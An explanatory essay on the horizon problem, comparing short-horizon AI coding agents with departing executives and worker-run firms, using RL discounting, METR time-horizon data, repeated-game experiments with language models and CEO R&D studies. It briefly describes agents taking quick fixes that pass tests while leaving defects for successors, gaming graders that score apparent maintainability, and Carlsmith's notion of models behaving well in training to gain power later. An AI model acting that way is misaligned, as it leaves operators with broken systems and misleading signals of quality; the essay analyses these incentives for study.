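# Short-horizon AI agents in charge of long-lived systems and institutions

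## Background: kinds of horizon and kinds of long-lived system

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run programs and act over many steps. Suppose a company gives one a ticket, a written request to fix or change software, because its billing program sends some invoices twice. The agent must close the ticket by tonight, but the company expects to run the program for another ten years. The agent can add a check that catches duplicates just before they are sent, which takes twenty minutes, or repair the muddled order records that cause them, which takes all afternoon and involves changing forty files. Either way, the tests pass and the ticket closes tonight. But if the agent only adds the check, whoever adds refunds in year two will discover that the order records are unreliable.

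The billing program is an example of a long-lived system, meaning a codebase, firm, public body or physical asset that people expect to outlast whoever runs it now. Its administrator is the person or AI agent that runs it, and the successor is whoever takes over next. An AI agent's successor may be a person, another model, or a new session of the same model. Human administrators who are about to leave sometimes neglect investments whose benefits would come after they go. This is called the horizon problem. It is harder to say whether AI agents behave the same way, partly because people use "horizon" to mean several different things.

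Long-lived systems also differ in how soon neglect becomes visible. A bad patch may cause problems for the next programmer within weeks, while a water main can go without maintenance for decades before it bursts. For a firm, the delay is somewhere in between. AI may soon run firms too. The startup Skyfall plans to buy a small business and have its AI run the business, aiming to double revenue in six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

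### Five meanings of "horizon"

| Meaning | What it measures | The agent with the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring horizon | The last moment whose results count in the agent's reward, grade or pay | Tonight, when the tests run |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the agent can work out the consequences of its actions | Possibly years |
| Tenure | How long the agent stays in charge before something replaces it | A few hours |
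| Memory | How much of the past the agent can still consult | This session, plus any notes it finds |
| Reach of goals | How far off the outcomes lie that the agent itself is trying to bring about | Unknown |

Memory is the only one of these horizons that extends into the past. It still matters to the future, because an agent that starts with no memory depends on whatever its predecessor wrote down.

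The five horizons can differ in length within a single job. Suppose a capable agent looks after a billing program for a year. Its training treated each week as a separate run, graded on Friday by the number of tickets closed since Monday, and it learned to maximise that week's grade. If asked, it correctly explains that three days' work on the order records would save two hours a week for ten years, or over a thousand hours in all. It still doesn't do the work, because in three days it could close most of a week's tickets. Its planning horizon is ten years, and its one-year tenure is long enough to recover the three days within a few months. The problem is its scoring horizon, which is only one week.

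The same neglect can arise in other ways. If the grade covers all ten years but the job goes to a weaker model that can't trace a change through forty files, the order records stay broken because the agent can't plan the repair. If the model is strong and the grade covers ten years, but the agent's memory is wiped every night, it may begin the repair on Monday, leave no note, and on Tuesday mistake the half-changed files for a bug and revert them. These cases are hard to tell apart from the code alone, and their remedies have little in common. A notebook would help the agent that forgets, where a better grade would not, but it would give an agent whose grade stops on Friday no reason to make the repair.

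### Episode, reward and discount factor

The scoring horizon has its most exact meaning in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and receives a number, the reward, for how well they went. Training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. An episode is one bounded run, and any later reward doesn't count in training. A game of chess is a natural episode, and so is one software ticket, from opening the files to running the tests.

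Within an episode, rewards that come later may count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay, so the total that training pushes the agent to increase is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step of the episode. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward survives. An agent that chooses in this way, ignoring what its action makes possible later, is a myopic agent. With γ = 0.99 and one step a day, a saving that arrives after a year keeps about 2.6% of its weight, and one that arrives after ten years keeps practically none.

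Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, and a designer can weaken this effect by raising γ. Rewards that come after the episode ends, from step *T* + 1 onward, get no weight at all, even with γ = 1, when every reward inside the episode counts in full. The refund trouble in year two comes after the episode ends, so it doesn't count for the agent with the ticket.

The cutoff in a model's horizon can be hard to locate. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long analysis of whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is the natural-looking unit that developers decide to call an episode, such as a game or a conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring consequences, and it can be longer than the intuitive one. For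 example, language models learn by predicting the next token (a fragment of text), but as Carlsmith understands it, that training also pushes them to prepare for later tokens, so treating a single token as the episode would misjudge the incentive.

The length of a training run limits how long the incentivized episode can be. In Carlsmith's example of a run from January to July, the episode cannot exceed six months because nothing that happens later can influence the adjustments to the model. For the same reason, no training run of that length can correct a model for the state of its code in year ten. A grader can mark a patch down today for problems expected later, and that may work rather well, but the score then depends on the grader's forecast, and Carlsmith deliberately excludes such forecasts from the definition.

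None of this settles the last row of the table. In Carlsmith's illustration, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting gold coins over all time. The two goals may earn the same reward within the ten minutes, so the reward alone does not determine which one the model learns. Training with a short scoring horizon applies no direct pressure to care about the distant future, but it does not guarantee that the agent will be indifferent to it.

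### What departure means for an AI agent

Unlike a mayor, whose term ends on a publicly known date, an AI agent can leave its role in at least four ways. Each corresponds to a different length of time in the role, and the shorter periods are nested within the longer ones.

The shortest stay ends with the task. The ticket closes, and the next ticket may go to a different agent.

A session can end before the task does. A language model works from a context window, the text it can take in at one time. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* points out that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance declines well before the limit. Osmani judges that a 24-hour run will not fit in any window now in prospect. Long jobs therefore pass through many sessions, which Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving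 with no memory of the previous shift. Each new session uses the same model, with the same abilities and (as far as anyone knows) the same goals, but without the history. Human institutions have nothing quite like this, since a new mayor, for example, usually has different aims from the last one as well as lacking the history.

The third kind of stay lasts as long as a contract. The operator may switch to another company's model, or give the job back to a person, for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

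Finally, the model version itself is retired. In its *Model deprecations* schedule, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, after which requests to that model fail. Claude Opus 4.1 has a version date of 5 August 2025 and was retired exactly a year later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months from its version date. If each model lasted about thirteen months, a codebase that runs for ten years would outlast nine in succession. Many operators will switch sooner, because newer versions arrive long before the old ones are retired. The same schedule lists five versions of Opus in active service at once. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) after retirement, and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

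Comparisons between agents and people depend partly on whether the agent knows that it is leaving. An executive with a year to go can plan around the date. Anthropic posts its retirement notices on a web page and emails them to customers, so a model has no particular reason to know its own retirement date unless someone tells it. The end of a session is easier for an agent to anticipate. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, a habit that engineers called "context anxiety" and addressed by adding context resets. This is only one model's habit, and rushing because space is short is different from neglecting a successor, but the approaching limit did change how the agent worked without anyone asking it to.

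### How far agents can work alone

The most widely quoted measure of what an agent can do unaided is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. "Task time horizon" is a safer name, because the measure relates to planning and skill and is not directly connected to the scoring horizon or to tenure.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. METR explains the procedure on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes humans, and finds the task length at which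 that chance is 50%.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days for a skilled person. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, so it needed harder ones to measure horizons this long.

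The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true value of a 27-hour estimate could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

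METR says that the hours in a time horizon are hours of human labour, not the length of time an agent can run without a person. Agents typically finish several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks near its own horizon of a little over two hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

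Agents look less capable in reports of work inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, says the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the priorities. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal figures with METR-style estimates for matching models and found that, at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed. The comparison relies on converting scores from another index into METR's hours, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The direction of the gap fits METR's own caveats.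 Its tasks are self-contained, and METR says the right human comparison is a new hire or freelance contractor with little prior context, whereas work on a ten-year-old codebase depends mostly on prior context.

The figures show that the planning horizon is growing quickly, at least on tasks with clear answers. The scoring horizon is not growing with it, because METR's measure describes how hard a task is, and the agent is still scored when the task ends. An agent that finishes a 27-hour task passes the automatic check whether its code is tidy and well documented or tangled.

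If the task time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass ten working years of human labour in just under three years. An agent with that horizon might build the whole billing program in weeks. Evaluators would score the program at the end of those weeks, so the score still wouldn't measure how well it works in its tenth year.

Training also favours tasks whose results can be checked quickly. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review). The condition of a codebase in ten years is among the slowest outcomes in software to confirm.

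Longer tasks help somewhat, because an agent has to deal with problems caused by its own early shortcuts. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. If developers train on episodes of that length, problems that the shortcuts cause before the episode ends count against the agent, but its successor still has to deal with any that appear later.

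## Why a short time in charge lowers investment

Suppose an administrator can spend 100 hours now repairing the billing program's order records. The repair will save 30 hours a year for eight years, until a planned redesign makes the old records irrelevant. It will save 240 hours for the 100 spent, so the company should want it. The administrator may not want it, because some of the savings will come after the administrator has left.

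In general, an investment costs *c* now and yields *b* a year for *n* years, and the administrator has *T* years left. Returns within those *T* years count in full. Later returns belong to the terminal value, the worth of the system at the moment the administrator leaves. The administrator's score counts them at the terminal weight *w*, which runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Without discounting, the administrator invests only if

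$$b\cdot\min(T,n) + w\cdot b\cdot\max(n-T,\,0)\ \ge\ c.$$

The first term adds up the returns that arrive before the administrator leaves, and the second adds up the returns that go to the successor.

With four years left, the administrator personally recovers 120 hours and makes the repair whatever *w* is. With three years left, the administrator recovers only 90 hours, 10 fewer than the repair takes. The 150 hours saved later must make up the difference, so *w* has to be at least 10/150, or about 0.07. The minimum rises to 0.22 with two years left and 0.33 in the final year.

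These weights are fairly low because the repair saves much more time than it takes. If it saved 13 hours a year instead of 30, it would still save slightly more than it takes (104 hours against 100), but an administrator in the final year would need a *w* of about 0.96 to justify it. Departing administrators therefore drop marginal projects first and may still carry out excellent ones.

Impatience can also stop the repair. Suppose the administrator will stay for all eight years, and each year's saving arrives at the end of that year. With a discount factor of 0.8, the eight savings are worth 99.9 hours today, just below the cost, so the administrator turns the repair down. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth about 154 hours, and the repair goes ahead. Raising *w* would not change the decision at 0.8, because the administrator is already due to receive every hour saved.

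Discounting and early departure make each other worse, as the last column of this table shows.

| Years left | Hours saved before leaving | Hours saved afterwards | Lowest *w*, no discounting | Lowest *w*, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 90 | 150 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 60 | 180 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 30 | 210 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Economists have long argued over a version of this problem in firms run by their own workers, as in the former Yugoslavia. In *Why Has the Labor-Managed Firm Failed*, Pejovich (1992) assumed that workers lose all claim on the firm's earnings when they leave, which amounts to *w* = 0. The workers can take this year's profit as wages and save it at 10% interest, or leave it in the firm. If they expect to stay one year, reinvestment must return 110% a year to match the savings account, because they must recover the whole stake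 plus interest. The required return falls to 26% for a stay of five years, 16% for ten and 13% for fifteen. The repair to the order records returns 30% a year, so by Pejovich's formula it is worthwhile for workers who will stay five years but not for those who will stay four.

Pejovich meant this as an argument against worker-run firms. Dow (2018), in *The Labor-Managed Firm in the Long Run*, replies that the problem appears only under artificial constraints that workers' control doesn't require. Ellerman (2018), in *On some alleged ‘problems’ and alleged ‘solutions’ in the labor-managed firm literature*, thinks that the problem is real where leavers cannot get back what they reinvested, and that a capital account for each member solves it. They disagree about remedies, but on either view *w* = 0 results from the firm's rules, which could be different. Olesen (2007), in *The Horizon Problem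 Reconsidered*, argues that a remedy can also go too far, since the majority in a cooperative will set exit payments in their own favour and then invest too much.

A short stay can also cause overinvestment if the administrator can postpone the cost. In another of Pejovich's examples, a machine costs $1,000,000 and earns $118,326 a year for 15 years. At 10% interest those earnings are worth only $900,000 today, so the firm shouldn't buy it. But if a bank lends the money for 20 years, the repayments are $117,460 a year, and the current workers gain $866 for each year they stay. Their successors keep repaying the loan for five years after the machine has worn out. The equation above doesn't cover this case because in it the administrator pays all of *c* at the start.

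### Hidden information

If the company knew everything the administrator knows, it could order the repair or reward the administrator for it immediately. But the company usually can't tell at the time whether the administrator chose well. For instance, either fix for the duplicate invoices passes tonight's tests.

Narayanan (1985), in *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results*, showed that managers can have a reason to favor quick profits even when they are not about to leave. Suppose a manager can choose a project that earns 50 next year or one that earns 80 in three years, and that employers see the profits but not the choice. Good profits next year suggest an able manager, so the quick project raises the manager's wages two years sooner. The manager takes it, and the shareholders lose the better project. Narayanan found that this incentive is weaker for managers with more experience,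 longer contracts or riskier firms. Intuitively, employers already know how good an experienced manager is, and in a risky business one good year may be luck.

Hidden information doesn't always favour the quick project, though. In Thakor's (2020) model, from *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, managers prefer long projects because these let them extract more from the firm for themselves, so some firms are better off insisting on short ones. *Managerial Entrenchment, Reputation Building and the Optimality of Short-Term Projects* also reverses Narayanan's link, with managers choosing long-term projects to build a reputation and short-term ones to make themselves hard to remove. The effect of tenure is also less simple than the equation implies. In *Are CEOs Myopic?*, Levesque, Phan and colleagues (2014) simulated chief executives who maximise their total bonuses, and found that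 research spending rose with tenure and then fell.

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) showed why managers might inflate their results even if investors could see through it. Managers in Stein's model can secretly "borrow" from next year's earnings, for example by skipping an investment that would have paid off. Each further dollar borrowed costs more than the last, because managers give up the least valuable investments first. Investors see only total earnings, which they use to forecast the firm's future. Each year, managers sell a fraction *s* of their shares.

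An extra dollar of earnings today is worth more than a dollar to this manager. Investors raise their forecast for every future year by some fraction *a* of that dollar, which lifts the share price by *a*/*r*, where *r* is the interest rate, and the manager sells some shares at the higher price. The cost arrives next year, when the manager bears it only on the shares that remain. In equilibrium, the most that the manager will sacrifice next year for one more dollar today is

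$$k = \frac{1+r}{1-s}\left(1+\frac{s\,a}{r}\right).$$

A manager who sells nothing (*s* = 0) stops at the right place, 1 + *r*, or $1.10 at 10% interest. If the manager sells a tenth of the shares each year and investors give current earnings a weight of one half, *k* rises to about $1.83, so the manager rejects hidden investments that would return 80% in a year.

Investors expect managers to inflate earnings by a certain amount and subtract it, so the share price is right on average. But a manager who stopped inflating earnings would only look worse than the others, because investors would still subtract the usual amount. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Managers and investors would both prefer honest earnings figures, but if investors believed the figures, managers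 would have a reason to inflate them again.

The model also predicts that managers will first cut investments that look like ordinary running costs, such as extra staff time for clients or a temporary price cut to win customers. Skipping a new factory fools nobody, because a factory is easy to identify in the accounts. The damage is therefore hard to measure from accounting data. Stein also rejects a popular piece of counterevidence, that share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investments. If managers demand excessive returns, they will announce only very good projects, so prices should rise even when firms invest too little.

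I think the most useful lesson here concerns *w*.

A share price reflects investors' forecast of the firm's future worth, so the manager in Stein's model has a stake in terminal value, but only as investors estimate it from this year's earnings. The larger that stake, the more the manager inflates those earnings. Raising *w* can therefore backfire if the estimate of terminal value depends on figures that the administrator controls. A coding agent would be in a similar position if a grader scored its patches by how maintainable they look.

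### Backward induction

Administrators also rely on favours. A supplier may send a technician on a Sunday because the administrator will decide next year whether to renew the contract. If the supplier knows the administrator will be gone by then, it has less reason to help. This effect is separate from the calculation of whether an investment will pay off.

In each round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In round ten, defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), and there is no later round to punish it in, so both defect. In round nine, both players know that they will defect in round ten regardless. Cooperating now gains them nothing later, so they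 defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each player finishes with 10 points, when steady cooperation would have earned 30. Reasoning from the last round back to the first is called backward induction.

The argument works only if each player is certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a small doubt can be enough to restore cooperation. If each player thinks that the other might copy its partner's last move, both can rationally cooperate until close to the end.

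People behave more like this than like the strict theory. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reported a new one. Players learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect. As they gained experience, they first defected earlier in the game, but this change could be very slow. In most versions of the game, cooperation in the last round was near zero or soon fell to a low level.

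Language models differ widely in how much they cooperate when they know a game is about to end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them in repeated games with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Affonso couldn't tell whether Claude kept cooperating because of something like a commitment to fairness or because it failed to apply backward induction.

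A model that defects at the end of a game hasn't necessarily reasoned backward through the whole game. It only needs to recognize that no rounds remain, as a Mixtral agent did in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* when it said there were "no future rounds to consider for reciprocity".

The remark in that 2025 paper came from a game of only three rounds. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but showed no sign of reasoning backward from the last round. It seemed to have learned a general association between finite games and selfish play.

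Cooperation is easier to sustain when nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 2 points now and, if the partner never cooperates again, loses 2 points in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), which exceeds one when *p* is above 0.5, so cooperation can then be the better choice. Mathematically, *p* acts as a discount factor. There must be no upper limit on the number of rounds that both players know, because backward induction could start from it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that had no information about the end kept cooperating at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through all 15 rounds.

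Hiding the date does much less to encourage investment. An administrator who is equally likely to leave after one year or seven expects to recover 120 hours from the repair, the same as one who is certain to leave after four. If the expected stay is only two years, an administrator with *w* = 0 will refuse the repair whether or not the date is known. So hiding a model's retirement date from it might preserve its cooperation with other agents, but would give it no new reason to repair the order records.

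### Pride, reputation and care for successors

So far the administrator with *w* = 0 has had no professional pride, no reputation to protect after leaving and no concern for whoever comes next. Many people have all three, and each changes the result in a different way.

Pride adds a reward for doing the job properly, whoever benefits. In the final year, an administrator who spends 100 hours on the repair gets 30 back, so pride has to be worth the other 70. But the same pride would also justify a 100-hour repair that saves 30 hours this year and nothing afterwards, so it can lead to unnecessary work as well as good maintenance.

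Care for successors is more selective, because it depends on what they will receive. In the equation, it raises *w*. An administrator who values a successor's hour at a third of his or her own will make the good repair in the final year and reject the useless one. But the administrator has to foresee what the successor will need, so this care can't help an agent that is unable to plan that far ahead.

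The effect of reputation depends on what the next employer can see. If employers check the state of the order records two years later, a departing administrator has a reason to leave them in good order. If they see only the number of tickets closed before the departure, concern for reputation makes the final year worse, for the reason Narayanan gave. Holmstrom (1999) found that concern for reputation fully disciplines managers only under narrow assumptions, and that discounting and risk aversion both weaken its effect. It also does little to discipline someone who is retiring. An AI agent whose session ends with the ticket has no next job, but the company that sells the model has customers to keep.

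Laboratory games give some idea of how common these motives are. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, had 180 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that could end after any round. Players submitted one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. The second player in each pair could also base each choice on what the first had done. Someone who returns cooperation only when the game will continue must be doing it for the sake of later rounds. Most of the cooperation was of this kind. Some players also cooperated in the last round, when they had nothing further to gain.

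Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, followed 94 people through as many as 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the games for about a week, then stabilized. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the roughly 40% of players they call "resilient cooperators". That figure can't be read as a value of *w*, because these players had a partner who could respond in the next round, and a departing administrator's successor usually can't.

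## Evidence from executives, mayors and others near the end of a term

Most of what economists know about administrators near departure comes from chief executives, because listed firms publish what they spend each year and name the person in charge. The usual test is research and development (R&D), a clear case of spending whose benefits arrive much later. *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions* (Du and Lin, 2011) cites an estimate that research keeps its value for five to ten years and advertising for one to five. US accounting rules nonetheless charge both against profit in the year the firm spends the money, while they spread the cost of a factory over its life. A chief executive who cuts $10 million of research therefore adds $10 million to this year's profit before tax. Much of the loss will fall on a successor, since the median chief executive stayed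 only six years in the sample used in *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2013).

### Do departing chief executives cut research?

Dechow and Sloan (1991) found in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* that chief executives spent less on R&D in their final years, and that the cut was smaller where they owned stock in the firm. Both results fit the equation for the administrator's choice. A bonus tied to this year's earnings doesn't depend on what happens after the executive leaves, so the terminal weight *w* is close to 0, and owning shares raises it.

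The drug company Eli Lilly is an example of the pattern. Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, report that its research spending fell from 20.75% of revenue in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007, when its chief executive, Sidney Taurel, was about to retire. It immediately rose to 21.13% under his successor. But the percentage would also fall if revenue grew faster than the research budget, and nobody can observe what Lilly would have spent under a chief executive who was staying.

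Studies with larger samples disagree. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Gibbons and Murphy (1992) expected to find cuts in R&D and advertising in executives' final years. They had shown that executives typically have little time left in the job compared with the time investments take to pay off, that earnings-based bonuses are an important part of their pay, and that they respond to those bonuses in predictable ways. But R&D and advertising spending tended to be largest in the final years. Butler and Newman (1989) compared firms whose chief executives were in their last year with matched firms and found no cut.

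A firm in trouble may cut research and lose its chief executive at about the same time, so research can fall before a departure for unrelated reasons. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), as summarised by Du and Lin, tested this using changes of chief executive between 1971 and 1989. They found that departing executives did not reduce R&D in their last full year or in the year of the change. After accounting for performance, including its effect on who leaves, they found no significant link between the year of departure and R&D, advertising or capital spending.

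If the horizon problem caused cuts in R&D and advertising, they should be clearest before routine retirements, because those executives know their leaving date well in advance. Murphy and Zimmerman found lower R&D and advertising around the change of executive at firms doing badly, but no significant difference at firms doing well.

Another problem is that different kinds of firms hire different kinds of executives. A biotechnology company might spend 20% of its sales on research and have a chief executive aged 48, while a cement maker spends 1% and has one aged 63. A comparison of the two would show that the executive nearer retirement spends less on research, even if neither company had changed its budget in years.

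Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, argued that most of the evidence for cuts comes from comparisons of this kind. When Cazier followed the same chief executives of large and mid-sized US firms over time, the cuts disappeared. In *The CEO career horizon problem*, a master's thesis covering 290 large US firms from 2010 to 2020, Lammertink (2022) found that the result depended heavily on the method. Lammertink compared executives within industries, then within firms, and finally compared each executive with his or her own earlier years. In the last comparison, research spending was higher when less time remained, the opposite of the expected result.

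None of this proves that departing executives are indifferent to how soon they will leave. A board can easily see the research budget, and if it worries about a final-year cut, it can pay the chief executive to avoid one. Ramanan and Gong cite work by Cheng (2004) suggesting that pay committees do this. If they succeed, research spending will look normal even if the executive was strongly tempted to cut it.

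Ramanan and Gong accept that research falls before retirement but doubt that executives cut it out of self-interest. In their model, shareholders want the reduction. Suppose a chief executive learns privately that a promising drug won't work. Cancelling it would save money, but would also reveal the bad news and lower the share price. An executive with ten years left will usually cancel, because the truth will come out in that time anyway. One who retires in six months may prefer to say nothing, keep the project going and sell shares at the higher price. The temptation grows with the size of the project, so shareholders let a retiring executive start less research.

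Ramanan and Gong conclude from this argument that giving the executive more shares makes matters worse. Research falls before retirement even if the executive owns the whole company, because the owner still wants a good price from the next buyer. This is a theoretical possibility, and Cazier doubts that the pattern it explains exists. Still, a fall in research spending is weak evidence of neglect by itself, because the cut might be protecting the firm from a different abuse.

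Evidence on whether shareholders lose from a shorter horizon is mixed too. Illness gives a better test than retirement because it is unplanned. In *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) searched the news for US chief executives who became seriously ill, or whose close relatives became seriously ill or died, between 1992 and 2015. They kept 60 cases in which the same person ran the firm before and after. These executives left sooner than others. While they were still in office, their firms' R&D spending fell relative to similar firms by 0.75% of total assets, from an average of 6.52%, and capital spending fell by 1.84% of assets, from an average of 3.10%.

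Yet profits and share returns improved, the firms returned more cash to shareholders, and there was no sign of increased earnings manipulation. Aktas and colleagues conclude that the executives had stopped funding projects that weren't worth the money. In the published version (2021), they suggest that competition among senior managers for the top job may have helped.

Sixty cases is a small sample, and a grave illness changes more than a person's expected time in office. One would also expect better results soon afterwards if managers skipped investments that pay off slowly. The rise in share prices is stronger evidence because investors try to look ahead, although in Stein's model they can't see which investments a manager has skipped.

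Some executives also seem to become more ambitious on behalf of their successors as they near retirement. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu (2025), in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, studied patents from 105 US oil and gas firms between 2003 and 2017. They classed renewable energy as radical innovation, because its returns were distant and uncertain, and cleaner ways of using fossil fuels as a safer kind. Radical innovation was highest under chief executives who were either far from retirement or very close to it, and lowest in between. Joo and colleagues attribute the late rise to a wish to leave a legacy. Renewable energy may satisfy that wish better than most investments do, because people are more likely to remember who built a wind farm than who repaired the order records.

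### Shortening the pay while the executive stays

Retirement is a poor test of how a short horizon affects executives, because other things differ too. A retiring executive is older, has usually had years to fill the board with allies, and may be leaving because the firm is in trouble. An ideal test would shorten an executive's horizon overnight and leave the person, the firm and the job unchanged. In 2005 an accounting rule came close to doing this by accident.

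The rule concerned stock options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it gains value when the share price rises. Firms usually make executives wait three to five years before they can use their options, and an option "vests" when the wait is over. If the share price jumps but will fall back within a year, executives whose options have vested can profit by buying at the fixed price and selling at the higher one, while those whose options have not vested can't.

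Before FAS 123-R, US firms did not have to count the value of options as an expense. The rule applied even to options granted years earlier that had not yet vested, but firms could avoid the charge on those by letting them all vest before it took effect. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), Ladika and Sautner studied 723 firms that did this. Their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%, the largest drop at these firms in ten years. The executives were still in their jobs, but they now cared about the share price at a much earlier date.

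A simple comparison between these firms and others would still be misleading, because each firm chose whether to speed up vesting. Fast-growing firms tend to pay in options and to invest heavily. The firms that sped up vesting might therefore invest more than others even if doing so had made them cut back.

Ladika and Sautner avoided this problem by using differences in when firms' financial years ended. The rule applied to each firm from its first financial year beginning after 15 June 2005. A firm whose year ended in December had to comply from January 2006, so it could accelerate only during 2005. A firm whose year ended in May had until spring 2006. Most firms had settled on a year-end long before anyone proposed the rule, so the date by which a firm had to decide was close to random.

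An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose that 30% of the firms with an early deadline accelerated in 2005, against 10% of the firms with a later one, and that average investment that year was $2 million lower in the first group. If the deadline affected investment only by prompting firms to accelerate, then a gap of 20 percentage points in acceleration produced the whole $2 million. The effect at a firm that accelerated because of the deadline is therefore

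$$\frac{\text{difference in average investment}}{\text{difference in share of firms accelerating}}=\frac{-\$2\text{ million}}{0.30-0.10}=-\$10\text{ million}.$$

Ladika and Sautner found that the chief executives cut capital spending and R&D, and that total investment fell by $14 million at the median accelerating firm. Executives whose horizons had shortened the most made the largest cuts. Soon afterwards these firms reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the next year their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

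This sequence closely matches what Stein's model predicts when managers can sell more of their shares early. In an earlier draft of the paper, Ladika and Sautner (2014) found cuts only in industries with little competition, and mostly at firms that few financial analysts followed. Both findings fit the model, because a firm with strong rivals may suffer for its cuts before the executive has time to sell, and an analyst who watches a company closely is harder to fool.

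The draft also checked other explanations. If firms with December year-ends were simply different from firms with May year-ends, the difference should have appeared before 2005, but it didn't. Nor had the firms switched from buying equipment to leasing it. Over the two years after 2005, the firms that accelerated trailed the stock market by about 14% after adjustment for risk, which suggests that their shareholders eventually lost. This last comparison is weaker than the others because it compares firms that chose to accelerate with the whole market.

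The size of the cuts is less certain than the fact that they happened. In the 2014 draft, capital spending at the median firm fell by an estimated $3 million relative to the firm's industry, and the estimated fall in R&D was too imprecise to rule out chance. The published estimate of $14 million covers capital spending and R&D together, and the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the difference between versions is large enough to mention when quoting the $14 million. Both estimates apply only to firms whose decision to accelerate could depend on the deadline, and some managers may have pushed for acceleration themselves.

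Unvested options also keep executives in their jobs, since those who leave usually forfeit them. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, a study of the same 723 firms, found that the rate of voluntary departures by chief executives rose from 5% to 21% after acceleration. Some of them may have cut investment because they could now sell sooner, and others because they could now leave without forfeiting their options. Either way the incentive came from their pay, but the accounting rule did more than shorten the scoring horizon.

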